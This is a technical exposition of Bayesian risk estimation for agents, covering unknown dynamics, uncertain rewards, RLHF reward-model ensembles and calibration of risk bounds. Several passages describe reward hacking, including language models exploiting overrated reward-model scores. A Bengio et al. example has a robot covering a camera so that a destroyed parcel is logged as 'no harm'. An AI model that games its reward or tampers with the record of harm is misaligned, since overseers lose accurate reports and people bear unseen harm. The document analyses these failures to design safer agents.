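Multiplying the chances of surviving each of the ten steps gives 0.554, which leaves a risk of 0.446, the same as the average over the two models. At the gate, the first attempt fails with probability 0.5. After that failure, the robot knows that the gate never opens, so each later attempt fails with probability 1 and the product stays at 0.5.

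This works in general because the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The Bayes-adaptive process uses these conditional probabilities in its one-step rule. The updates are necessary even if the policy is a fixed list of actions, because the probability of the second step still depends on the outcome of the first.

BAMCP gets the same result without these updates by keeping one drawn model throughout each simulation. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a proof by induction, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose that among the simulations that have reached some history h, each model M occurs with its posterior probability, p(M | h). The simulated agent chooses its action a without looking at the drawn model, so the choice doesn't change those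 proportions. Among the simulations that then move from the current state s to a next state s′, each model occurs in proportion to p(M | h) × P_M(s′ | s, a), as Bayes' rule requires.

The proof assumes that the agent does not use the sampled model to choose its actions. Guez and colleagues mention that the simple default policy that takes over in the last part of a simulation could depend on the sampled model. This may help guide a search for reward, but in a risk estimate it would repeat the mistake about U and L, because the simulated robot would know which way leads home.

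### Safe in the mean model, unsafe under the belief

Moldovan and Abbeel criticise two earlier methods for judging safety by the best estimate of the transition probabilities while ignoring how uncertain that estimate is. Their counterexample has two equally likely environments with three states, A, B and C, and a single action. Starting from A, a policy that keeps repeating the action is unsafe under the belief, yet safe in the mean model. These transitions, for example, have that effect:

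| State | Next state in one environment | Next state in the other | Next state in the mean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | B | B | B |
| B | A | C | A or C, 50% each |
| C | A | C | A or C, 50% each |

In the second column the robot always gets home, and in the third it gets stuck in C forever. Once it has left A, its probability of returning is therefore 50%. In the mean model, it has a new 50% chance of returning at every step from B or C, so it is certain to get home eventually. A designer who required a 98% chance of getting home would approve the trip after checking the mean model, and would lose the robot half the time. Estimating the averages more carefully would not help, because they are already correct.

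Moldovan and Abbeel also derive the exact correction that the mean model needs. Write ρ(M, s) for the risk from state s in model M under a given policy, and P_M(s′ | s) for the chance that the next state is s′. Then

E[ρ(M, s)] = Σ E[P_M(s′ | s)] × E[ρ(M, s′)] + Σ Cov[P_M(s′ | s), ρ(M, s′)]

where both sums run over the possible next states. The mean model leaves out the covariances, which are positive when the models that make a state easier to reach also make it more dangerous. On the first two steps of the ten-step bridge, the models in which the robot is more likely to survive the first step are also those in which the second is safer. The covariance is −0.01, which turns the mean model's 0.19 into the correct 0.18. With two attempts at the gate, it is +0.25 and turns 0.25 into 0.5.

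The correction doesn't reduce the computation, because finding the covariances requires computing the risk in every model. For their exploration method, Moldovan and Abbeel replace the correction with a simpler penalty, which can overestimate a policy's risk under the belief but never underestimates it.

They tested the difference in a simulation of a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater but never leave. An explorer without any safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. An explorer that had to meet a 98% safety level in the mean model did just as badly. Whether the rover can climb a particular slope is fixed, as with the gate, but the mean model treats every attempt as a new chance to succeed. Planning in the mean model took about 2.6 seconds per step, against 5.9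 for the method with the penalty, but the time saved was small and the safety requirement had no visible effect. A single patch of terrain can't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

Planning in the mean model has had mixed results for collecting reward. Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with a method that plans in the mean model and adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. On one small benchmark the two scored almost the same, at 387.6 and 386 points, but in a maze BAMCP scored 965 and the other method 185. The bonus also affects these scores, so they don't isolate the effect of using the mean model.

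### When the agent does not know its own state

So far the robot has known which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it receives only observations, such as blurred camera images, and holds a belief about its state too. The risk given belief is then an average over both unknowns:

E[ρ(M, s, π) | D] = Σ ∫ ρ(M, s, π) p(M, s | D) dM

Here ρ(M, s, π) is the risk when the robot starts from state s, and the sum runs over all states. MIT lecture notes contain the version for a known model, in which the value of a fixed plan is the belief-weighted average of its values from each state. The plan can make later actions depend on later observations.

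The weights have to be joint probabilities. Suppose the robot has just felt itself slide. It now assigns a probability of 30% to the planks being greasy, 30% to being near the edge, and 20% to both, since a slide is evidence for both. If it falls half the time when both are true and never otherwise, its risk of falling is 10%. Multiplying the two 30% probabilities to get the chance of both would put the risk at only 4.5%.

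Particles, sampled states that stand in for the full distribution, make such averages practical. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) uses them to approximate averages under the belief, so the probability of being safe at a given moment is roughly the share of particles in the safe region. The probability of staying safe throughout is a different quantity, and the paper notes that the usual method of limiting it carries only the safe part of the belief forward to the next step. The table for the ten-step bridge does the same, because the failure probability on each line applies only to a robot that survived the earlier steps.

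The number of possibilities can be very large. *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (Lemberg and Indelman, 2025) considers a robot that is unsure of its own position and of the positions and classes of the objects around it. With five possible classes and ten objects, there are nearly ten million combinations of classes. Many methods keep only the most probable combinations and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. Lemberg and Indelman warn that the resulting belief is overconfident, and that the robot can't assess its risk at all if it dropped the true combination. On the one-step bridge, dropping the greasy model would lower the risk given belief from 2.9% to 1%.

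Lemberg and Indelman's alternative keeps every combination. Once the positions are fixed, the classes of different objects are independent, so a sum over ten million combinations can split into ten sums of five terms each. They show that the probability of safety can be split this way for a fixed sequence of actions, under some simplifying assumptions. The computation then grows polynomially with the number of objects instead of exponentially.

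## Uncertainty about rewards and about what counts as harm

So far the bad event, the robot falling into the river, has been obvious. But an agent can also be uncertain about what is good or bad in its environment. This is easy to handle if the agent observes its reward at every step. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) give an agent in a grid world a single belief over transitions and rewards, using Dirichlet distributions for the transitions and Normal-Gamma distributions for the rewards. A Normal-Gamma distribution expresses uncertainty about both the mean and the spread of a bell curve. Each step gives the agent evidence about both the transitions and the rewards.

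A robot seldom observes whether its designer approves of what just happened. It has a reward function that somebody wrote in advance, a few demonstrations, or people's ratings of past behaviour, and these may not cover the situation it is in.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no sensible value for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through it. Under inverse reward design, the robot instead treats the function as evidence about what Alice wanted, given the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

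The reward for a path is a weighted sum, w·φ, where φ counts features of the path, such as squares of grass, and w contains the points for each. Alice's written weights are w̃, her intended weights are w*, and M̃ is the training environment. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour in M̃ that is good by her real standards:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

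Here φ̃ is the average feature count of a robot that follows w̃ in M̃, and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over her intentions:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward function she could have written.

Say the training environment has two ways to the target. One takes eight steps on dirt, and the other takes six steps, four of them on grass. Each step costs a point. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it across the grass, and she writes the first. With β = 1 and four equally likely intentions, the posterior is as follows:

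| Intended penalty per grass square | Intended penalty per lava square | Chance that Alice writes the dirt-path reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 44.7% |
| 0 | 100 | 11.9% | 5.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 11.9% | 5.3% |

The probability that Alice wants the robot to avoid grass rises from 50% to 89%. If the robot trusts her less (β = 0.5), the probability rises only to 78%. The probability that she wants it to avoid lava stays at 50% for any β, because neither path contains lava and its penalty is always multiplied by zero. The robot can therefore rely on what it has inferred about grass, but it has learned nothing about lava.

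The robot still has to use that knowledge. If it maximises expected reward, it can replace the posterior with the average weights, because a path's reward is linear in the weights. Averaging the rewards therefore gives the right expected reward, whereas averaging transition probabilities could give the wrong answer over several steps. But averaging the rewards also discards the uncertainty. If lava is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100 points, the average is zero and the robot drives in.

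The shortcut doesn't work for the probability of harm. If one lava square is harmful, they all are, so averaging square by square would overstate the risk of a long path, as the mean model did on the ten-step bridge.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. The robot draws a set of candidate weights from the posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. They found it much more reliable to take the worst case separately at each step, because then a single candidate with a lava penalty is enough to keep the robot out of lava. If the robot instead uses one candidate for the whole path, that candidate must have the worst value for every kind of terrain at once, and a small sample may not contain one.

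Comparing actions by their worst-case reward also requires a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If an action's features are all zero, its reward is zero under every candidate reward function, so the robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under every candidate. In a preliminary comparison, measuring each path against the average feature counts from training worked best.

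### Unforeseen lava

The experiment used grid maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps also had 5% lava. The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the two simpler versions, the robot had direct indicators of terrain. One tested side effects and included a lava indicator whose weight had made no difference in training. The other tested reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Its two sensors agreed about every square in training, but in the test one classified lava as the target and the other as grass. In the two harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers per square and had no indicator for lava. The written reward gave 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. It came either from a regression on 1,000 examples of those three terrains or from a classifier that first assigned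 each square to one of them.

In the simple versions, the robot that used inverse reward design reliably avoided lava, while the robot that took its reward function literally often entered it. Results with the regression were similar. Both robots did worse with the classifier, because it has only three terrain classes and must assign lava to one of them, which is sometimes the target.

A program played the part of Alice, so the experiment is weak evidence about the mistakes real designers make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model of her errors is simple and leaves out systematic bias. Their method also requires the candidate rewards to include one close to the intended reward. They doubt this would hold if the robot saw terrain as colour values, because all the candidates are weighted sums. The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, requires only that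 the agent can do Bayesian inference over the possible rewards.

The more basic problem is that worst-case planning avoids everything unfamiliar, even the giant pot of gold in their example. They expect that the robot will have to ask the designer questions.

### Learning what a demonstrator wants

One of their approximations turns the written reward into imaginary demonstrations of good behaviour, and β sets the number of demonstrations. When real demonstrations exist, the robot can use those. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and its Bayesian form produces a posterior over reward functions, R. Under the usual likelihood, a demonstrator in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(c Q(s, a)), where Q is the total reward available after that action if all later actions are optimal. The parameter c expresses confidence in the demonstrator,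 ranging from random action at c = 0 to practically no mistakes when c is very large.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this posterior to ask how bad a policy might be. They define its loss under R as the reward it gives up compared with the best policy:

loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

The robot draws many reward functions from the posterior, computes the loss under each, and sorts the losses to estimate the value at risk. This is the loss that a stated share of the posterior does not exceed. Because the number of draws is limited, the robot reports a slightly higher value. With 1,000 draws, a share of 95% and a confidence of 95%, it reports the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. This adjustment protects against unlucky sampling, but not against a posterior that puts too little weight on the real reward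 function.

In 200 random grid worlds the 95% value at risk exceeded the true loss 98% of the time. An earlier guarantee, which makes no use of the posterior, would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the bound that Brown and Niekum got from one. They also compared three driving policies after a single demonstration of safe driving:

| Policy | Average collisions | Bound from the posterior | Worst-case bound |
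|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound is computed with the reward function that makes a policy look worst, however unlikely that reward function is given the demonstration. In the driving example, the demonstrator changed lanes at random, while the only safe policy preferred the right lane. This difference affected the bound more than the other policies' collisions did, so the safe policy ranked last.

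These results depend on c. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time and the robot assumed c = 50, the bound often fell below the true loss because the robot treated mistakes as preferences. Values between 1 and 10 worked well. A robot in the field isn't told which value to use, and a few demonstrations may not be enough to estimate it. More demonstrations can at least settle what the demonstrator prefers. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the robot choose questions that should lower the value at risk of its policy.

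Value at risk has a weakness of its own: it ignores how large the losses beyond the cut-off are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace it with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the worst stated fraction of cases. They also have the robot optimise its policy directly, by maximising

λ × E[V(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[V(π, R)]

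where both terms refer to the posterior over R. At λ = 1 the robot cares only about the average and at λ = 0 only about the worst cases. For instance, a shortcut over a red carpet may be worth 10 points with a probability of 95% and −90 with a probability of 5%, while the detour is certain to be worth 4. The shortcut has the better average, 5 points, but its worst 5% average −90. A robot that maximises the mixture takes it only if λ is above about 0.99.

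Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory machine where the cost of leaving old parts in place was uncertain. The cost was low on average, with a small chance of being very high. At λ = 1 the policy never replaced a part. At λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest of four stages and sometimes replaced parts in the two stages before that.

In a second test, a demonstrator had walked only on white floor, and the robot had to cross a region with red squares. When the robot maximised CVaR of its own reward at λ = 0, it took a shortcut through one red square, because some candidate reward functions also penalised white floor heavily, which made a long walk on it risky. When it instead maximised CVaR of its margin over the demonstrator, it avoided red squares. The posterior and the level of caution were the same in both cases, so asking for a "cautious" robot doesn't determine which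 route it should take.

The method requires known transitions and finitely many states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous problems with unknown transitions. Neither version bounds the true loss, and Brown and colleagues say the method does not guarantee safety.

### Reward models that share a mistake

Developers of language models face Alice's problem on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. Responses unlike any that people compared correspond to the lava. If training goes on long enough, the language model finds responses that the reward model overrates, and the score keeps rising after the quality has stopped improving, which is called over-optimisation.

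In 2023, researchers tried to limit reward hacking with ensembles, which are sets of reward models that give different scores where the data don't settle which score is right. Ensembles are also used for transition models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the three rules that Coste and colleagues compared for combining the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two, which are more cautious, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but found that the models in an ensemble can share failures.

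Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules approximate one formula, in which r is the uncertain score and β is the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point:

cautious score = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

As β grows, the result approaches the average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If r has a normal distribution, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β. If eight of ten reward models give a response 1 point and the other two give it −1, the average is 0.6. The formula gives 0.18 at β = 1 and −0.84 at β = 0.1. The variance rule gives a similar score of 0.24 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it gives −2.96, far below any score in the ensemble. The paper is purely theoretical and warns that the cautious score is only as informative as the distribution behind it.

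Bayesian reward models are another way to get such a distribution. They hold a posterior over the weights of a single network, and *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes using its spread as a penalty during training. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists ensembles as the predominant method. It also covers models that predict a mean and a variance for each response, but that variance reflects noise in people's judgements (aleatoric uncertainty) and can be small for a response unlike anything in the data. Ensembles can need less compute if their members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small trainable adapters (LoRA). *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which the adapters worked better against reward hacking than separate final layers.

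None of this helps when every member makes the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of the error an average removes. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of κ between them, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² × (1/J + κ(J − 1)/J)

If the models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of a single model's error variance, and averaging a hundred leaves 50.5%. Disagreement among the models measures only the part of the error that averaging removes, so it can be low even when the error they share is large.

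They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared error. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error on that response leaves all the scores unchanged.

The shared error matters most when something searches for high scores. In best-of-K selection, a language model writes K responses and the highest-scoring one is chosen. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors are roughly normal and have no constant offset, the chosen response's score exceeds its true value by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. For the hundred models with σ = 1, that limit is 1.5 points with ten responses and 2.6 with a thousand. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score before selection, which helps only if the penalty is large for the responses that the reward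 model overrates.

The measurements give limited support for relying on that. Afrin and Shihab report that their simulations and audits of real models agree with the theory, but that disagreement becomes a less useful warning as the search intensifies. They cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which the estimated epistemic uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their errors. Estimates may have improved since then. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) combines an ensemble with a second network to score the individual steps of a solution. It reports better-calibrated scores than the methods it was compared with on four benchmarks, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies more closely. But calibration on a benchmark is an average over typical solutions, and training against a reward model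 pushes toward unusual ones.

A measure of quality from outside the ensemble can expose an error that all the models share. A single noisy measure isn't enough, because its own noise looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab use two measures with independent errors, ideally of different kinds, such as an exact checker for the answer and a separate judge.

### When harm and its record come apart

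An agent can be uncertain about the definition of harm in the same way that it can be uncertain about a reward. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that people have specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the agent's posterior covers the possible interpretations as well as the workings of the environment. Each model M then includes an interpretation of harm, and the risk given belief averages over these interpretations.

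A robot told not to damage parcels may not know whether getting one wet counts as damage. On one route it breaks 1% of parcels and, independently, splashes 40%. The risk is 40.6% if water counts as damage and 1% if it doesn't. If the robot assigns a 30% probability to water counting, the risk given belief is 12.9%. After a thousand trips it would know the splash rate precisely, but the 30% would be unchanged. The uncertainty about what counts as damage is epistemic, and the data that could reduce it have to come from the people who gave the instruction.

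Bengio and colleagues describe a harder case, in which such data arrive all the time and still don't help. Suppose a camera inspects every parcel and writes "harm" or "no harm" in a log. The agent considers two hypotheses about the entries. Under the first, which can be called "occurred", an entry says "harm" when a parcel has been damaged. Under the second, "recorded", it says "harm" when the camera registers damage. The hypotheses agree about everything else. Bayes' rule gives their relative odds after data D:

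P(occurred | D) / P(recorded | D) = [P(occurred) / P(recorded)] × [P(D | occurred) / P(D | recorded)]

While the camera works, each entry is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the last factor is exactly 1. Odds that start at nine to one are still nine to one after a million correct entries. The probability of the lava penalty stayed at its prior value for the same reason.

The two hypotheses disagree about actions that interfere with the camera. Suppose the robot could cover the lens and throw a parcel off the bridge, which destroys the parcel 99% of the time. The risk is 99% under "occurred" and zero under "recorded", because a covered camera registers nothing. With odds of nine to one in favor of "occurred", the risk given belief is 89%.

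If the robot takes the action anyway, the log entry is "no harm". That entry had a probability of 1% under "occurred" and 100% under "recorded", so the odds of "occurred" fall from 9 to 0.09, and its probability drops from 90% to about 8%. The risk given belief of repeating the action is now also about 8%. The action looks much safer because the robot applied Bayes' rule correctly to a false entry.

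A cautious agent can keep a set of plausible hypotheses and judge an action by the highest probability of harm under any of them, even if another hypothesis is more probable. Bengio and colleagues use this approach to derive upper bounds on the true risk. In their method, a hypothesis stays in the set if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. For a small enough α, the set will very probably contain both the "occurred" and "recorded" hypotheses for as long as the recorder has not failed. If "occurred" also counts tampering as harm, the agent can avoid the first instance of tampering and so never receive the false entry that would mislead it.

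A lot depends on that first instance. In the parcel example, an α of 5% would keep "occurred" in the set after one false entry, but a second would cut its probability to about 0.1% and remove it. A camera that breaks by itself would lower the odds of "occurred" just as much, and the agent can't prevent that by being cautious. Under a third hypothesis, the log is a fallible report and a covered camera shows nothing. This hypothesis would survive false entries because it predicts them as well as "recorded" does. But no entry could count in its favour either, so its weight would come entirely from the prior.

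An agent that respects every hypothesis the data can't rule out might also do very little. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple hypotheses will fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as harmful. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the agent some evidence about which actions it can take.

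## Why the estimate differs from the true risk even with a sound model

An agent's risk estimate will usually differ from the true risk because limited data leave several models plausible. This holds even if the true environment is among the agent's models, the agent knows what counts as harm, and it computes the risk given its beliefs without error. An incomplete list of models, or a search for actions that look safe, can make the estimate less accurate.

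### Right on average across many bridges

Suppose environments are drawn from the agent's prior, so that each model is true as often as its prior weight implies. Then, however much data the agent has, the bad event happens in a fraction r of the cases where its risk given belief is r.

To prove this, write R(D) for the risk given belief after data D. Among the cases that produce D, each model is true as often as the posterior implies, so the bad event happens in a fraction R(D) of them. Now pool every data set for which R(D) = r. The fraction in the pool is a weighted average of numbers that all equal r:

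P(bad event | R = r) = E[P(bad event | D) | R = r] = E[R(D) | R = r] = r

The first step is the tower law of conditional expectation, which *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) applies in the same way to probability forecasts in general. Statisticians call a forecast with this property auto-calibrated. According to *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026), if a forecast is auto-calibrated, nobody could distinguish the real outcomes from random draws made with the forecast probabilities.

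Suppose the robot faces 1,000 one-step bridges, 900 dry and 100 greasy, which matches its prior. Before crossing each bridge, it watches one other robot cross.

| What the robot sees | Dry bridges | Greasy bridges | Risk given belief | Expected falls when it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe crossing | 891 | 80 | 2.6% | 24.9 out of 971 |
| A fall | 9 | 20 | 14.1% | 4.1 out of 29 |

Each estimate equals the average true risk in its group, but no single bridge has a true risk of 2.6% or 14.1%. The robot's estimate averages 2.7% on dry bridges, where the true risk is 1%, and 4.9% on greasy ones, where the true risk is 20%. With so little data, the estimate stays close to the prior mean, so it is too high when the environment is safer than the agent expected and too low when it is more dangerous.

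Calibration also doesn't require the agent to learn anything. A robot that ignored the other robot and always answered 2.9% would satisfy the identity too. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) makes the same point about a weather forecaster who gives the same forecast every day, the long-run frequency of rain.

When the slip rate is unknown and the number of trials is fixed, the observed frequency of slips is the only estimate that is right on average in each environment separately. After 20 trials without a slip, that estimate is zero, and a designer should not accept zero as the risk of crossing a river.

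The identity is still useful for checking software. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) relies on the fact that exact posteriors, averaged over data simulated from the model, return the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe a related test:

1. Draw a parameter from the prior and simulate data from it.
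2. Have the program draw a sample from its posterior for those data.
3. Find the rank of the original parameter within that sample, and repeat many times.

If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely. A program that ignores the data and returns the prior would also produce equally likely ranks, so Modrák and colleagues add test quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood. They also note that a simulation can't reveal a mismatch between the model and the process that generates real data.

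### Twenty safe trials

Suppose the slip rate, q, can be anything between 0 and 1. With only two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution is called a Beta distribution. In Beta(a, b), a is the count for slips and b the count for safe steps, so the mean slip rate is a / (a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

After 20 safe trials, the robot's posterior is Beta(1, 21), so its risk given belief is 1/22, or 4.5%. The posterior probability that q exceeds some value x is (1 − x)²¹. This equals 5% at x = 13.3%, so 13.3% is the 95% upper credible bound. The posterior mean drops to 1% after 98 safe trials, but the upper bound takes 298 trials to drop that far.

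The 4.5% estimate can be too high or too low. If the true rate is 0.1%, the robot will almost certainly see 20 safe trials and then overestimate the risk by a factor of 45. If the true rate is 10%, it will still see 20 safe trials 12% of the time, and then its estimate will be less than half the true risk.

The robot could instead start with a more confident prior, Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1% and counts as 100 imaginary trials. The same 20 safe trials would then give a mean of 1/120, or 0.8%, and an upper bound of 2.5%. If the true rate is 5%, a run of 20 safe trials still happens 36% of the time. When it does, the estimate is a sixth of the true risk, and the upper bound is half of it.

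More trials correct the estimate, but slowly. If 5% of steps really fail, the two robots' estimates will on average develop like this:

| Trials | Slips expected | Estimate from Beta(1, 1) | Estimate from Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 9.1% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 15 | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The confident robot's estimate reaches 4% after about 300 trials and 15 falls into the river. A designer who wants to prevent the first fall can't rely on the data to correct such a prior in time.

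The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the prior matches the environments the robot will meet, so a confident prior isn't necessarily a mistake. If bridges' slip rates really do follow Beta(1, 99), only 0.6% of bridges have a slip rate above 5%. In that case, the 0.8% estimate is calibrated, and the uniform prior's 4.5% is far too high.

In *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, Gustafson and Greenland (2009) measure the effect of a mismatched prior for a lab that studies many different exposures and diseases. They simulate 500,000 studies in which most effects are close to zero, and count how often a 95% credible interval contains the true effect. With a prior that matches the simulated effects, the intervals contain the true effect 95.0% of the time and are about half as long as ordinary confidence intervals. Mixture priors that allow for too many large effects raise this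 coverage to 95.8–97.3%, while those that allow for too few lower it to 89.8–91.7%, so it is safer to make the prior too wide than too narrow. Gustafson and Greenland also recommend using hierarchical priors to learn from earlier studies how much effects vary. A fleet of robots could learn in the same way how slip rates vary from bridge to bridge.

A robot can't find out from its own beliefs whether its prior is a good match. Dawid considers a forecaster who gives a probability each day and learns the outcome the next day. Someone picks a subset of the days, using only information available before each outcome. If the forecaster is coherent, meaning its beliefs obey the laws of probability, it is certain that over an infinite series of such days the frequency of the event will match its average forecast. Both robots therefore expect to be well calibrated. Dawid finds this disturbing, because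 the forecaster has to dismiss any evidence of poor calibration, however strong. Joseph Kadane, in a published comment, doesn't find this certainty unreasonable, since it concerns only the infinitely far future. Dawid doubted that any coherent prior could correct its own calibration, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. Someone outside the agent therefore has to compare its estimates with what happens.

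### Credible bounds and confidence bounds

A 95% credible bound is a statement about the rate, given the data. After 20 safe trials, the robot with the uniform prior assigns 95% probability to q being below 13.3%. For a 95% confidence bound, the 95% describes the rule that turns data into a bound. Whatever the true rate, the rule must have at least a 95% probability of producing a bound no lower than that rate. Statisticians call this probability the rule's coverage. After 20 safe trials, the standard bound is the rate at which such a run would have a 5% probability. Solving (1 − x)²⁰ = 0.05 gives 13.9%, without using a prior.

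The calibration identity has a counterpart for credible bounds. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues prove in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* (2004) that a bound's coverage, averaged over the prior, equals its stated level. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that coverage at each true value can differ from this average. For example, a robot that is 90% sure the planks are dry can give 1% as its 90% credible bound. This bound is correct on every dry bridge and wrong on every greasy one, so its coverage averages 90% over the prior but is either 100% or 0% on any given bridge.

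The robot with the Beta(1, 99) prior has a similar problem. If the true slip rate is 5% and the robot observes 20 trials, its 95% credible bound reaches 5% only when it sees two or more slips, which happens 26% of the time. The uniform prior does much better. With that prior, the bound after 20 trials with no slips is 13.3%, which is too low only if the true rate is higher. This error is most likely when the true rate is just above 13.3%, where a run with no slips happens 5.8% of the time, compared with the nominal 5%.

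Heinrich and colleagues find equally good coverage in their simplest example, where physicists count events to set an upper limit on the rate of a process. With a flat prior and no background events, the 90% credible limit is above the true rate at least 90% of the time, whatever that rate is. They call this limit's exact agreement with the frequentist limit a coincidence, and warn that in other problems some true values may never fall inside the 95% credible interval.

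With enough data, credible and confidence bounds usually agree. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior in a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters approaches a normal distribution around the true value, with a spread that depends on how informative the data are and not on the prior. Suppose the robot's 10,000 trials include 500 slips. The 95% credible bound is 5.37% under the uniform prior and 5.32% under Beta(1, 99), and the confidence bound is 5.37%.

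How closely estimates from different priors agree depends on the number of slips as well as the number of trials. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior mean after n safe trials and no slips is a / (a + b + n). Even after a million safe trials, a prior with a = 0.1 therefore gives about a tenth of the estimated risk that a prior with a = 1 gives. The choice of prior matters for longer when the harm is rarer.

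Credible and confidence intervals can also differ no matter how much data is collected, if the data can't identify the quantity of interest. Gustafson and Greenland discuss a study of silica dust and lung cancer that had no data on smoking. Studying more workers would not show how much of the difference in cancer rates was due to smoking, so the credible interval always depends on prior beliefs about it. A conventional confidence interval avoids such beliefs only by assuming that the bias is exactly zero, and its coverage falls rapidly if that assumption is wrong. In this case the credible interval is usually more robust.

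A credible bound on the risk also differs from the highest risk in a credible set of models. Suppose a robot must cross a bridge of ten planks with independent slip rates, and has seen 20 safe steps on each. Its 95% credible bound on the risk of the whole crossing is 53%. If it builds a 95% credible set by limiting every plank's rate to 22%, the worst model in the set has a risk of 92%, because that model puts all ten planks at their limit. Russel and Petrik make this point about expected reward in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, and construct sets that give tighter bounds from the same posterior.

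### Safety margins set from few data

An agent can also misjudge risk by setting a safety margin from its single best estimate. Gerrard and Tsanakas calculate the size of this error in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). Their main example is an insurer that wants only a 1% chance that its losses will exceed its capital. It assumes that losses follow an exponential distribution with an unknown mean θ, which it estimates as θ̂, the average of n past losses. If the estimate were exact, capital of 4.6 times θ̂ would be enough.

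For a capital of c, the true probability of failure is exp(−c/θ). Suppose θ̂ is equally likely to be 30% too low or 30% too high. The insurer then fails with a probability of 4.0% or 0.25%, which averages 2.1%. The two errors don't cancel, because the curve is convex and too little capital adds more risk than too much capital removes. Averaging over all possible data sets, with ε as the nominal failure rate, Gerrard and Tsanakas get

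failure rate = [1 + (1/n) × ln(1/ε)]⁻ⁿ

The unknown θ has dropped out, so the insurer can calculate its real failure rate without knowing the true mean. They find the same independence from the true parameters for normal, lognormal and Weibull losses, among others. With ten past losses, the failure rates are:

| Distribution of losses | Nominal 1% | Nominal 0.5% | Nominal 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
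| Exponential | 2.26% | 1.42% | 0.52% |
| Normal or lognormal | 3.23% | 2.24% | 1.04% |
| Weibull, fitted by maximum likelihood | 5.31% | 4.39% | 3.24% |

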